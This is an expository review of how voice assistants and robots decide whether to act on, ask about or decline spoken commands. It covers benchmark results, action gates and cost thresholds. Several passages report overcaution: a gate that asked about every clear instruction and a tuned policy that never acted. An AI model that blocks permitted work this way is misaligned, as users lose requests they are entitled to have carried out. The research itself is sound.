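The sound of a command contains clues that a transcript leaves out, such as whose voice it is and how far away the speaker is. Audio language models, which process sound directly, could in principle use these clues. *Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* (Zhang, Hu and Sun, 2026) introduces VGBench, a benchmark of 1,018 items that tests whether they do. For each item, a model must choose whether to stay silent, answer in words or call a software tool.

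The benchmark has 395 recordings of side talk, in which one person speaks both to the assistant and to someone nearby, and the model should act only on the words meant for it. In another 223 recordings, people think aloud, quote someone or express regret in words that sound like commands, and the model should stay silent. The remaining 400 items use synthetic voices to test whether a model notices a change of speaker. In one version, the person wearing the device gives a command from close by, and the model should act. In the other, the wearer begins the conversation, but after a 0.6-second gap a bystander gives the same command from farther away, and the model should stay silent.

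None of the six models did well when a bystander spoke instead of the wearer. Step-Audio-R1.1, the model from the earlier test, almost always chose the right tool for the wearer's commands but stayed silent for only 1% of the bystander's. Kimi-Audio stayed silent most often, for 14% of the bystander's commands, but chose the right tool for only 53% of the wearer's. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, released in September 2026, stayed silent for 7% of the bystander's commands. Three methods that changed how a model processed the audio, without retraining it, raised the best result for their base model from 1% to only 6%.

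The models made different mistakes with side talk. Qwen3-Omni tended to act on whatever it heard first, Gemini on what came later, and Step-Audio on both. A simple rule that corrects one model might therefore make another worse.

Training helped much more. After Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni on examples from the benchmark, it stayed silent for 91.3% of the bystander's commands in a separate test set and still chose the right tool for every command from the wearer. But the bystander's commands differed from the wearer's in voice, distance and timing. When only the voice differed and the bystander was close to the microphone, the trained model stayed silent just 50% of the time. It had learned to rely partly on distance, so it would still act on many commands from people standing next to the user.

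The model also ignored 60% of the wearer's own commands when they sounded far away. Zhang and colleagues count this as correct, because their rule for wearable devices is to obey only a nearby user. That rule would work badly for a home robot, whose owner often calls from across the room. It could also lead the robot to ignore someone who has fallen in the hallway.

The trained model didn't rely on distance consistently, either. When the wearer sounded distant from the start of the recording, rather than only during the command, it ignored at most 6% of the commands. A second training run, which varied distance and timing separately from the voice, made the model better at ignoring nearby bystanders but lowered its accuracy at calling tools on another test from 90% to 83%. Training on the benchmark also made little difference when people were thinking aloud. The first trained model stayed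 silent for 52% of those recordings, compared with 50% before training.

*WearVox* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,842 real recordings made with multi-microphone smart glasses in places such as offices, cars, parks and streets. Its side-talk test combines 582 recordings of side talk with 500 genuine requests, so a model that always stayed silent would score about 54%. Three small open models scored between 47.0% and 60.4%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 88.2%, or 91.4% when it reasoned before answering, which added almost a second to its response time.

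Differences in wording probably explain much of why Gemini 2.5 Flash did well on WearVox while the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash did badly with VGBench's bystanders. In WearVox, what people say often reveals that they are talking to someone else, and GPT-5 scored 73.8% there using only a transcript. VGBench gives the wearer and the bystander the same command, so a model can't tell them apart by their words. A household assistant needs to handle both cases, because a guest who says "unlock the door" to another guest uses the same words as the owner would.

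Several microphones make the task easier, because the small differences between their signals show which direction a voice comes from. WearVox compares two trained versions of a model based on Meta's Llama 4. One received a single audio channel, made by combining the microphones to focus on the wearer. The other also received the original signal from one microphone, which raised the side-talk score from 85.4% to 93.9%. Many robots also have cameras, which could show whether a speaker is facing them. Neither benchmark tests this, although Zhang and colleagues mention that earlier systems used gaze among other signals.

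An assistant can detect that a command was meant for it without identifying who gave it. Ivry and colleagues point out that a user might say "fifteen" and a bystander "fifty", and an assistant that hears both words correctly could mistake the second for the user's correction. A common safeguard is to record the owner's voice in advance and measure how closely each new voice matches it. This works less well when the speech is short or overlaps with other voices, and both are common in commands given at home.

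Even a good voice match doesn't establish whether the speaker is entitled to give the order. Latif and colleagues treat the recorded user as entitled to request every action in their tests, and say that their score does not assess permission for particular actions. A family robot would need to assess this, because it may recognise a six-year-old's voice perfectly when she asks it to turn on the hob, which she shouldn't be able to do.

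### An action gate tested on recordings

If models rarely stay silent when they should, a separate action gate might decide when to act. Latif and colleagues tested this on WearVox recordings and VGBench's speaker changes. An audio language model, Qwen2-Audio, proposed a tool call, and the gate decided whether to run it, ask a question or do nothing. To estimate addressedness, the probability that speech was meant for the machine, the gate used the probability Qwen2-Audio gave to "yes" when asked whether the speech was directed at the assistant. The gate also used Whisper's confidence in the transcript, the risk of the action and, where a recording of the user's voice was available, how well the speaker matched it. Latif and colleagues tuned the gate on 30% of the recordings and tested it on the rest.

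Adding a gate reduced the share of side-talk recordings for which the model ran a tool call from 41.2% to 7.9%. The share of genuine requests that the model served fell only slightly, from 88.4% to 84.6%.

| System | Side talk acted on | Genuine requests served | Cases with a question | Silent for a bystander's command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts directly | 41.2% | 88.4% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Threshold on transcript confidence only | 36.5% | 79.0% | 24.7% | 6.8% |
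| Best prompt, no gate | 19.4% | 84.7% | 0% | 23.5% |
| Gate, addressedness judged from transcript | 21.6% | 83.0% | 31.2% | 24.9% |
| Gate, addressedness judged from sound | 7.9% | 84.6% | 33.4% | 65.8% |

Good speech recognition is not enough, because people talking to each other nearby can speak clearly, and the recogniser can then give their words a high confidence score. With a threshold on transcript confidence, the model asked questions in about a quarter of cases but still acted on 36.5% of side talk.

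Using the transcript to judge whether speech was addressed to the assistant helped more, but was still much worse than using the sound. With the transcript, the gate let through 21.6% of side talk, nearly three times as much as with the sound. The comparison is fair because the same model made both judgements and only its input changed, but it shows only that the sound helps this particular model.

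A small detector trained to recognise speech meant for the assistant did better at this than Qwen2-Audio. With the detector, the gate acted on 6.2% of side talk, and on 4.1% when the detector also used differences between the microphones. The detector took about 9 milliseconds per recording, compared with a median of 142 for the language model, so speed is no obstacle. But the team had trained it on part of WearVox, and on VGBench it was less accurate than the language model, so a detector trained on one device may not work on another.

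Latif and colleagues tested only three open models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and no commercial ones. The gate reduced mistakes with side talk by similar amounts for all three, but stronger models might make fewer to begin with. The researchers had samples of the user's voice for only 214 of VGBench's items and none of WearVox's, so the gate assumed a perfect match for the rest. The results are therefore stronger evidence about recognising side talk than about recognising the owner.

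The recordings also contain no answers to the gate's questions, so the researchers had to assume them. The figure of 84.6% is based on the assumption that every question to a genuine user succeeds. If only 80% succeed, the gate serves 79.0% of requests.

The assumption about bystanders may matter more for safety. The gates triggered a question in roughly a third of the side-talk recordings, and the researchers counted these as interruptions, not wrong actions. But in Portland, the Echo took background conversation as a "yes". If the assistant mistakenly heard a "yes" after one in ten of these questions, the share of side talk it acted on would rise from 7.9% to about 11%.

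### Whether the speaker has finished

To avoid acting before a correction arrives, a machine has to judge whether the speaker has finished. Many systems treat a short silence as the end of a command, but people also pause to think. A pause after "fifty" sounds much the same whether or not "sorry, fifteen" is coming. Ivry and colleagues add that noise can cover the start of a correction and make an unfinished request seem complete.

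*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on 100 recordings made by twelve people. The speakers made requests such as searching for a flight or changing a payment, with natural hesitations, pauses and false starts. In 21 of the scenarios, the speaker corrected a detail partway through. The agents passed only if they called the right tools with the right details.

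OpenAI's GPT-Realtime did best, but completed only 58.8% of the requests with corrections. Gemini Live 2.5 completed 47.1%, and the newer Gemini Live 3.1 completed 35.3%. A traditional pipeline, which passed Whisper's transcript to GPT-4o, completed 17.6%. The published percentages fit counts out of 17, not 21, so first and second place are probably only two recordings apart. The ranking is therefore uncertain, but no system handled corrections reliably.

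In one recording, the speaker asks for a flight to Rome on 1 June, then changes the destination to Milan and the date to 3 June. Gemini Live 3.1 called the search tool with Rome as the destination 2.27 seconds before the speaker finished. The pipeline also used Rome, because Whisper had finalized its transcript before the correction arrived and GPT-4o never received it. The same mistake can therefore come from acting too early or from finalizing the transcript too early, and a designer needs to check for both.

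Agents called a tool too early in between 10.8% of cases (GPT-Realtime) and 41.6% (Grok). Some early calls are harmless, such as a search for flights to Rome when the agent later searches for Milan and books the right ticket. An early call is dangerous when it has an effect in the world, and more so if the machine doesn't tell the user what it has done, because the user may not realise that there is anything to correct. Gemini Live 3.1 gave no spoken response in 22 of the 100 scenarios, but it had called a tool in 86% of those.

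A machine can also talk without acting. The system in *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) gives short replies during pauses but keeps listening, so it has usually heard the whole request by the time it calls a tool. It often interrupts people, but an interruption does less damage than a wrong action. A simpler system did better on some of the benchmark's measures because it waits for its turn and so never calls a tool too early.

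Khan's EarlyCommit, published in October 2026, takes the opposite approach and lets a robot start moving before the speaker finishes. After every word, a language model gives each object on a table a probability of being the one the speaker wants. The robot waits until one object's probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.9, then commits to that object. If the sentence ends before this happens, the robot asks which object the speaker means. With "pick up the black block on the right", for example, the number of objects that fit might fall from four to three at "black", to two at "block", and to one only at "right".

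The model chose correctly almost every time when it had seen the wording in training. Khan then added new synonyms, fillers such as "er", and simulated recognition errors. With a threshold of 0.9, the robot committed to the right object in 59.0% of clear instructions and to the wrong one in 5.0%, and asked in the remaining 36%. Across the tests with unfamiliar words, it was right 92–95% of the time when it committed, and saved about a second per instruction.

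These results depended heavily on how Khan calibrated the probabilities. When he calibrated them on words the model had seen in training, the scores looked excellent on familiar language. But on unfamiliar language, the robot was right only 81% of the time when it committed, below the 90% that the threshold implies, and its wrong commitments rose from 5.0% to 15.2%. This suggests calibrating a home robot on voices, rooms and phrases not used in training, and checking the calibration again after moving the robot to a new home.

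A stricter threshold could not remove the remaining errors either. Raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 changed no decisions, because the model's confidence rose above both values at the same word. About 4–5% of unfamiliar instructions still led to the wrong object, which is far too high a rate for an irreversible action.

EarlyCommit also provides little evidence about people who change their minds. The system estimates which object fits the words so far, not whether the speaker has finished, and it never revises a commitment. Khan's test sentences included fillers but no corrections such as "no, the blue one". He gave the model text instead of speech and did not use a physical robot. When a simulated recognition error turned one description into another, such as "black" into "back", every method he tested chose the wrong object in 5–7% of cases, because the wrong words described another object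 on the table.

### Combining the estimates

An action is right only if the machine heard the words correctly, the speech was meant for it, the speaker was entitled to ask and the speaker had finished. The chance that the action is right therefore cannot be higher than the chance that the least likely of these conditions is met. Suppose someone in a radio play says "turn on the gas". The recogniser may give the words a confidence of 0.99, and the sentence is clearly complete. But if there is only a 20% chance that the speech was meant for the robot, there is at most a 20% chance that turning on the gas is right.

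Latif and colleagues call this limit the evidence bound. Their three conditions don't include that the speaker has finished, but a designer can add this condition because the same logic applies to any condition that must hold.

The real chance is usually lower than the upper bound. If the conditions are independent, the machine can multiply their probabilities. In the earlier example, three values of 0.95 gave about 0.86, and a fourth lowers this to about 0.81. If the conditions are not independent, four values of 0.95 could give anything from 0.80 to 0.95. The result is 0.80 if the four kinds of error never happen together, because their 5% chances then add up to 20%, and 0.95 if they always happen together.

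In practice, some errors share a cause. When a second person talks over the user, it is harder to recognise the words and to tell who said them. Multiplying the probabilities then underestimates the chance that the action is right, which leads to unnecessary questions. Overconfidence has the opposite effect and is more dangerous. If a machine gives each of the four conditions a probability of 0.99 when the true figure is 0.80, it will calculate a 96% chance of being right, but the real chance is 41% if the conditions are independent.

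The combined probability required before the machine acts depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The machine should also keep the separate estimates, because they show where the uncertainty lies. Latif and colleagues give the example of a delivery order with a probability of 0.9 that the speech was meant for the assistant, 0.85 that the speaker was the account holder and 0.55 that the house number was correct. The product is 0.42, which is too low to place the order. The product alone doesn't show whether the assistant should check who is speaking, wait for the rest of the sentence or stay silent. The low estimate for the house number shows that it should ask, "Fifteen or fifty?"

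## When is a question worth its cost?

In Latif and colleagues' example, the delivery order had only a 0.42 chance of being right, which was too low for the assistant to place it. The chance needed to act depends on how much the user gains from the right action, how much harm a wrong one does, and how much trouble a question causes. Latif and colleagues combine these three amounts in a rule for choosing between acting and asking.

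### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that the proposed action is what the user wants. G is the gain from a right action, C is the cost of a wrong one, and κ (the Greek letter kappa) is the cost of a question in time and annoyance. If the machine acts at once, it gains G with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so acting is worth on average

pG − (1 − p)C.

Suppose that a question always clears up the doubt. The user then always gets the right action but has to put up with the question, so asking is worth

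G − κ.

Acting is at least as good as asking when the first amount is no smaller than the second. Rearranging gives

(1 − p)(G + C) ≤ κ.

The left side is what the machine expects to lose by not asking. In a share 1 − p of cases, the user misses out on the gain and also suffers the damage. A question is worth its cost when this expected loss is larger than κ. Dividing by G + C gives the probability that an action needs:

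p ≥ 1 − κ/(G + C).

Latif and colleagues set G at 1 and κ at 0.3. If a mistake carries a loss of 1, such as reading out the weather for the wrong city, the action then needs at least a 0.85 probability of being right. If the loss is 10, such as for sending a parcel to the wrong address, it needs at least 0.97.

These thresholds are hard to reach. With these values of G and κ, three separate estimates of 95% combine to about 86%, which justifies acting only if the loss from a mistake is no more than about 1.1.

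### Questions that fail

People sometimes give a vague answer, mishear the question or walk away. Let q be the probability that a question settles the matter, and M the cost of leaving a genuine request unanswered. If the machine does nothing after a failed question, asking is worth qG − (1 − q)M − κ, and the threshold becomes

1 − [(1 − q)(G + M) + κ]/(G + C).

Latif and colleagues set M at 0.5 in their experiments. If four questions in five succeed, the threshold for acting falls from 0.85 to 0.70 for the low-risk action, and from 0.97 to about 0.95 for the high-risk one. A question that might fail is worth less, so the machine should act on somewhat weaker evidence.

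The formula would have the machine take more risks with people whose speech it often mishears. It will probably have trouble with their answers too, so q is lower for them. At q = 0.5, the threshold for the high-risk action is about 0.90, which allows 3.5 times the chance of error that the original threshold allowed. A better response is to raise q, for example by letting these users answer with a button.

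The formula also assumes that a failed question leads to silence. If the machine instead mishears the answer and acts on it, the user also incurs C, so a question with an unreliable answer can be worth much less than the formula suggests.

Asking also makes little sense if nobody was talking to the machine. Latif and colleagues compare a question with silence in the same way. If α is the probability that the speech was meant for the machine, asking is worth αG − κ and silence is worth −αM, so the machine should ask only if

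α > κ/(G + M).

With their figures, this is 0.2. They add that designers will usually want a higher threshold, because questioning a bystander is awkward and wastes time. But the threshold should be much lower when silence could be disastrous. For the old man who has fallen in the hallway and says "call my daughter", G might be 10 and M 50. The assistant should then ask whether he needs help even if there is only a 0.5% chance that the faint voice was his and not the television's.

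### When there is no time to ask

κ should include any harm that happens while the machine waits for an answer. Suppose someone's sleeve is caught in a robot's gripper, and the robot hears something like "let go". Letting go could prevent an injury, but if the robot misheard, it could drop a hot pan. Let both G and C be 10. If a question cost only 0.3, the robot would need to be 98.5% sure before letting go. If the delay raises κ to 5, the threshold falls to 1 − 5/20, or 0.75.

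Urgency does not lower the threshold much if a mistake would be far worse than a delay. If the gripper is holding burning oil above a child, C might be 200, and the threshold would be about 0.98 even with κ at 5.

The Z20's headlights show how opposite commands can need very different thresholds. Turning the lights on by mistake does almost no harm, while a few seconds in the dark can be fatal. With G at 10, κ at 5 and C at 0.1, the car should turn them on if it is only slightly more than 50% sure that the driver wants this. Turning them off on a dark highway gains the driver little, and the driver can easily answer a question, but a mistake could kill someone. With G at 1, κ at 0.3 and C at 1,000, the threshold is 0.9997.

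The rule compares acting only with asking, so in an extreme emergency a designer also has to consider doing nothing. If κ is 12 and both G and C are 10, asking has a value of −2 even if the question succeeds, so acting is better than asking at any probability above 0.4. But at a probability of 0.45, acting has a value of −1, so it makes sense only if doing nothing would be worse.

### Where the rule comes from

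Latif and colleagues adapted their rule from work on pattern recognition. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best way for a recognition system to reject doubtful cases instead of guessing. A system that rejects more cases makes fewer errors, but somebody has to handle the rejected cases, often by hand. In the cost-based version, summarised in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the system should abstain when guessing has a higher expected cost than rejection. If a misread postcode costs 1 and a human check costs 0.1, the system should pass on any postcode it has more than a 10% chance of getting wrong. This rule gives the best trade-off only if the system's probabilities are accurate.

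Chow's rule doesn't account for whether the user wanted the machine to do anything. Horvitz addressed this in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) with LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. Horvitz assigned a value to each of four outcomes, in which the program acts or doesn't and the user wants it to or doesn't. Acting is the better choice when the estimated probability is higher than the one at which acting and not acting have equal expected value.

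LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted help. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was higher, and opened the calendar without asking when it was higher still. In one mode it asked aloud and listened for a reply such as "yeah" or "go away". If the user ignored it, it waited for a time that depended on the probability, then made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

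Horvitz also recommended that an uncertain program do less but do it correctly. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week. A robot could use the same idea to avoid some questions. If it is unsure whether someone wants bleach poured into the sink or the bucket, it can fetch the bottle and wait. The person will probably say what to do next, and the robot can undo everything it has done so far.

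A single threshold treats each decision separately, but a conversation may include several questions. In the 2000s, researchers such as Williams and Young began to treat spoken dialogue as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of a series of decisions in which the machine cannot directly observe a key fact, here what the user wants. The machine assigns a probability to each possible request and updates these probabilities after every answer. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, including the value of what it might learn from a question.

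Suppose a user wants to go to either the copy machine or the coffee machine, and both are equally likely. The recogniser outputs "copy" 70% of the time when the user wants the copy machine and 30% of the time when the user wants the coffee machine. After one "copy", the probability that the user wants the copy machine is 0.70. If the assistant asks again and gets "copy" again, this rises to 0.84, and a third "copy" raises it to 0.93. The calculation treats the three answers as independent evidence. In practice, a recogniser that turns one person's "coffee" into "copy" may do so every time, and each repeated question would then raise the assistant's estimated probability for the wrong destination.

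These dialogue managers were hard to build for real use. *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* (Williams, 2010) reports that the first "toy" systems confirmed the benefits of the approach. But *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) notes that finding the exact best policy takes too much computation, so designers rely on approximations. According to Latif and colleagues, current audio agents have largely abandoned this approach. The language model maps audio directly to an action, without keeping an explicit belief about what the user meant.

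### A wheelchair that learned what mistakes cost

Doshi and Roy (2008), in *Spoken Language Interaction with Model Uncertainty*, built a belief-tracking dialogue manager for a robotic wheelchair. The user tells the chair where to go, and the system looks for keywords in the speech recogniser's most likely transcriptions. It can then ask an open question, ask the user to confirm a destination, or start driving. It must weigh the small penalty for asking a question against the large penalty for taking someone to the wrong place.

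The designer may get these penalties wrong. In one of Doshi and Roy's simulations, the chair received 100 points for completing a request. The designer guessed a penalty of 50 points for driving to the wrong place, but the simulated user's true penalty was 500. The true penalty for an open question was 10. Under Latif and colleagues' one-step rule, the confidence threshold for driving is 0.93 with a 50-point penalty and 0.98 with a 500-point penalty. With the wrong guess, the chair would drive with up to a one in 15 chance of being wrong, instead of one in 60.

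One remedy is to have the user rate every action, so that the chair gradually learns how undesirable each one is. This improved the simulated chair's performance but is tedious for the user. The chair also has to make mistakes to learn how bad they are, which is unacceptable for irreversible actions.

Doshi and Roy instead let the chair ask for advice about its own decision, which they call a meta-query. For example, the chair says "I think you definitely want me to go to the printer" and then asks whether it should go. If it is less sure, it says so. A cautious user might tell the chair to go when it is sure but to check first when it is less sure. The answer shows how much risk the user accepts, without anyone having to assign a numerical penalty to a wrong journey.

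To use these answers, the chair keeps a sample of possible models of the user, about 15 in practice. The models differ in how heavily they penalize mistakes and in which words they match to which places. Under each model, the chair calculates how much worse each action would be than the best one. It then averages these losses across the models and picks the action with the lowest average. If even that loss is greater than the penalty for asking a meta-query, the chair asks one and drops the models that don't fit the answer.

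Four people tried the system in a total of 57 interactions. The chair completed all of them and never tried to drive to the wrong place. It also asked less as it learned. Meta-queries came up in 79% of dialogues in the first half of the interactions and 48% in the second. When someone asked for a particular place, the chair asked a meta-query in 76% of cases the first time, 73% the second time and 25% the third.

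The trial is too small to show that such a chair is safe. With no errors in 57 attempts, the true error rate could still be about 5%. In at least one published dialogue, the chair also showed its meta-query on a screen, where the user indicated the right action, so the recogniser could not mishear the answer. Many voice assistants lack this advantage.

In the simulations, the chair eventually performed about equally well whether it started with correct, neutral or severe assumptions about penalties. But when it started with severe ones, it also did nearly as well as possible while it was still learning. If a designer is unsure how bad a mistake would be, it seems better to guess too high and let the user's answers correct the guess.

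### Adding the option to decline

Asking is the wrong response to some commands. If someone tells a robot to drive down the stairs, a question such as "Are you sure?" only gives the person a chance to insist. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, extends the cost calculation to three actions: execute, ask or refuse, which is the same as decline. CATWAY is an action gate for robots controlled by language models. It estimates the probability that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, then picks the action with the lowest expected loss. Derner chose these losses:

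| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Decline | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Executing an unsafe instruction is by far the worst outcome, with a penalty of 20. Asking about one has a penalty of 2 because the person may insist and the robot may then give in. Derner shows that 2 is the right figure if a question alone has a penalty of 1 and one in 20 questions about unsafe instructions leads the robot to execute a confirmed instruction, since 1 + 20/20 = 2.

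Suppose an instruction is either clear, with probability p, or unsafe. From the table, the expected loss is 20(1 − p) for executing it, p + 2(1 − p) for asking about it, and 4p for declining it. Executing is better than asking when 18(1 − p) < p, so p must be above 18/19, or about 0.95. Declining is better than asking when 4p < p + 2(1 − p), so p must be below 2/5. Between these values, the robot should ask.

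The thresholds depend on what might be wrong with the instruction. If it is either clear or ambiguous, the robot should execute it when p, the probability that it is clear, is above 5/6, and otherwise ask. It should never decline in this case, because asking always has a lower penalty. If the instruction is either clear or infeasible, the robot should execute it when p is above 2/3, decline when p is below 1/4, and ask in between.

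When an instruction could be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, the robot should execute it only if the probability that it is clear exceeds the sum of 5 times the probability that it is ambiguous, 2 times the probability that it is infeasible and 18 times the probability that it is unsafe. For example, if an instruction has a 90% chance of being clear, 6% of being ambiguous and 4% of being unsafe, the weighted sum is 0.30 + 0.72 = 1.02. This is more than 0.90, so the robot asks. If there were no chance that the instruction was unsafe, the robot could execute it even with a 16% chance of ambiguity.

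If the designer raises the loss for executing an unsafe instruction, the robot executes less and asks more, but doesn't decline more often. Whether it asks or declines depends on the losses for those two actions, which the designer hasn't changed. A designer who wants more refusals has to raise the loss for asking about unsafe instructions.

### How CATWAY performed

Derner tested CATWAY on written instructions with three small language models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, each with and without a short reasoning step. The language model classifies each instruction ten times, then scores it once for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A statistical model combines the ten classifications with these scores to produce the probabilities. Derner fitted the statistical model on 432 household instructions and used it unchanged in all the tests.

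On 441 other household instructions, CATWAY's average loss was 0.28. The language model's loss was 0.83 when it chose the action directly and 0.57 when its prompt also included the loss table. CATWAY also had the lowest loss of the three on instructions for a factory arm and a delivery robot, and on a smart-home navigation test by other researchers. The prompt with the loss table often came close on these tests, especially for models with a reasoning step, and it needed one model response per decision instead of eleven. Two simpler gates that Derner fitted on the same household data did about as well as CATWAY outside the household test.

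CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any of the six model versions, even after a scripted user replied "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." But the other methods rarely executed them either. The prompt with the loss table did so four times in 852 first decisions, which is not a statistically significant difference from CATWAY's zero. Even at 20 points each, four executions add only about 0.02 to the average loss, so CATWAY's advantage comes mainly from avoiding smaller errors. Zero executions in 142 instructions is also compatible with an error rate of up to 2.1% for each model version, which is too high for tasks like giving out medicine.

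Because of its caution, CATWAY also executed only 72% of the clear household instructions immediately, compared with 92% when the model chose directly.

With two of the six model versions, a simpler version of the gate that used only the ten votes never executed a clear instruction, even when all ten votes were for "clear". Ten matching votes do not prove that an instruction is clear, so the gate leaves some probability for the other three conditions by adding a small number to each condition's vote count. Derner fitted this number on the household data. For Gemma without reasoning, it was 0.447, so ten votes for "clear" gave a probability of 0.89 that the instruction was clear and about 0.038 for each of the other conditions. Multiplying those three smaller probabilities by their weights of 5, 2 and 18 and adding the results gives 0.95, which is more than 0.89, so the gate asked every time.

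The cut-off for the added number is 5/12, or about 0.417, and Gemma's value was only just above it. On the factory and delivery instructions, all 42 of its unanimous "clear" votes were correct, so all 42 questions were unnecessary. The gate's average loss there was 0.27. If the fitted number had been one step lower on Derner's grid, at 0.398, the loss would have been 0.04. When a model's votes are nearly always unanimous, a tiny change in calibration can make a useful robot ask about everything. Adding the scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk prevented this, because they vary even when the votes don't.

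None of this work involved speech, so the robot always had the exact words, and scripted replies stood in for real people. Derner checked the plans as text and never ran them on a robot. An AI model helped draft many of the test items, which one person then checked. The results show that the gate can work with written instructions, but with a spoken command the robot may also mishear the words.

### Simulated choices between acting and asking

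Latif and colleagues' simulations include uncertainty about the words, the speaker and the addressee, but they use generated numbers instead of recordings. In each of 200,000 test cases, the machine considers one proposed action. The speech is meant for the machine 70% of the time, and noise determines how likely the machine is to have the right words. In the main test, 40% of the actions are high-risk, with C = 10, and the rest have C = 1. The table gives results for some of the policies. The last column is the average value per case after subtracting penalties for mistakes, questions and missed requests.

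| Policy | Wrong actions | Wrong high-risk actions | Ask rate | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 58.7% | 58.5% | 0% | −2.28 |
| Threshold on confidence in the words only | 14.0% | 14.2% | 65.5% | −0.19 |
| Thresholds on words, speaker and addressee, same for all risks | 1.4% | 1.4% | 58.9% | 0.43 |
| Same thresholds, but confirm every high-risk action | 0.8% | 0.00% | 65.6% | 0.47 |
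| Action threshold from the formula | 0.8% | 0.01% | 62.0% | 0.46 |
| Separate tuned thresholds for each risk class | 1.6% | 0.05% | 62.1% | 0.46 |

Confirming every high-risk action was the best policy and one of the simplest. The formula gave almost the same result. It requires a probability of 0.97 to take a high-risk action without asking, and the simulated evidence was so noisy that the probability rarely got that high. As a result, the gate acted without asking on fewer than 1% of high-risk requests.

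This result depends on the mix of actions and the cost of asking. When only 10% or 20% of the actions were high-risk, separate tuned thresholds did best. When Latif and colleagues raised the cost of a question from 0.3 to 1, a tuned fuzzy gate did best. This gate uses if-then rules to combine graded judgements such as "probably meant for me". Its ask rate fell from 62% to 41%. They expect tuned gates to be more useful in real homes, where the costs of mistakes do not fall into two classes.

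The tuned fuzzy gate also did better than confirming every high-risk action on the WearVox recordings. With the gate, the assistant asked in 33.4% of cases rather than 38.9%, and acted on 7.9% of side talk rather than 9.8%. Removing the gate's information about risk and retuning it so that the assistant asked equally often made wrong high-risk actions five times as common on the recordings and 65 times as common in the simulation.

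Hand-written rules can do badly without tuning. In the simulation, a fuzzy gate with such rules had an average value of 0.32, the lowest of all the policies that took risk into account. When the recogniser was overconfident, this gate got 7.4% of high-risk actions wrong, compared with at most 0.3% for the tuned and calibrated gates.

Another simulation tested waiting. The machine received each two-second request in five pieces, and 15% of requests contained a correction such as "fifty, sorry, fifteen". In principle, the machine should keep listening as long as the expected improvement in its decision from hearing the next piece outweighs the harm from the delay. The researchers used a simpler rule, under which the machine waits for the end of the request only if the action is high-risk.

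When the machine acted as soon as it could, it acted on the uncorrected words in 38.6% of high-risk requests that contained a correction. The waiting rule cut this to 2.4% and added an average delay of 0.44 seconds. Waiting for the end of every request gave the same 2.4% but added 1.08 seconds. Real corrections may be harder to handle, because the simulated ones always came before the request ended. The waiting rule doesn't help if someone makes a correction, such as "fifteen", a second after the machine has treated the request as finished.

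Latif and colleagues had one automatic tuning method maximise average value alone, and it failed by producing a gate that never acted and asked a question in 78% of cases. The payoffs help explain this result. With G at 1 and κ at 0.3, a question that always works is worth a certain 0.7, while acting at once is worth 1 at best and −10 at worst. A machine that only asks therefore loses at most 0.3 per request.

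The formula assigns the same penalty, 0.3, to the hundredth question of the day as to the first. Someone who has already answered 99 questions would probably set the penalty higher or switch the machine off. Latif and colleagues conclude that tuning should treat the number of questions as a separate goal. The other tuned gates used this approach, so designers could compare their error rates at any given ask rate.

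### Are the cost figures arbitrary?

Nobody can measure the harm of a scalded hand in the same unit as the annoyance of a question. A critic could fairly say that a threshold of 0.97 only looks precise, because someone made up the 10 and the 0.3 used to calculate it.

The rule needs only the ratio (G + C)/κ, not the three absolute values. If this ratio is N, the threshold is 1 − 1/N. N is the number of questions a user would accept to prevent one wrong action, so people can discuss it without agreeing on the monetary value of the damage. A person who would answer 20 questions to avoid one ruined dinner has chosen a threshold of 0.95, and someone who would answer 1,000 to avoid one flooded kitchen has chosen 0.999.

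A designer who picks a threshold of 0.9 instead of setting explicit costs still implicitly judges that preventing a mistake is worth ten questions, whether the mistake is a wrong song or an unlocked door. A table like Derner's lets other people see that judgement and object to it. They can also change the costs without retraining anything, because the costs are separate from the machine's estimates of what the user meant.

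How much a wrong value for C matters depends on the machine. Doubling C roughly halves the permitted chance of error, κ/(G + C), but this changes what the machine does only if its confidence falls between the old and new thresholds. In Khan's tests of a stricter threshold, the machine's confidence never fell in that range.

Derner recalculated CATWAY's decisions with other loss tables. When the loss for executing an unsafe instruction ranged from 5 to 100, CATWAY's average loss on the factory and delivery instructions stayed between 0.05 and 0.09. Under every table, CATWAY still beat the three methods that use the language model directly in most comparisons on the factory, delivery and household instructions. Its advantage on the navigation test was less stable. When the loss for asking a question was halved, CATWAY led in only 8 of 18 comparisons there, and the prompt with the loss table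 did better on average, even though it still contained the old figures.

These checks show that the method is fairly stable, but not that the figures are right. Derner scores each gate with the same kind of loss table that CATWAY is designed to minimise, which favours CATWAY. Derner also calls the losses a stated preference, and says that the operators of a real robot have yet to be asked for their own figures. Latif and colleagues' results are more sensitive, since the best policy changed when questions were penalised more heavily or risky actions were rarer. A designer should therefore test a gate with several plausible loss tables, and be wary if a small change makes it behave very differently.

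Deciding whose interests the robot should weigh is a harder problem. Doshi and Roy's wheelchair learns from the person sitting in it, which is reasonable when that person bears most of the consequences of a wrong journey. In a family home, the person annoyed by questions may not be the one who gets hurt. A father tired of confirming that the hob should go on may teach the robot to stop asking, even though his toddler can reach the pan. The robot should not give less weight to harm to other people just because its user is impatient.

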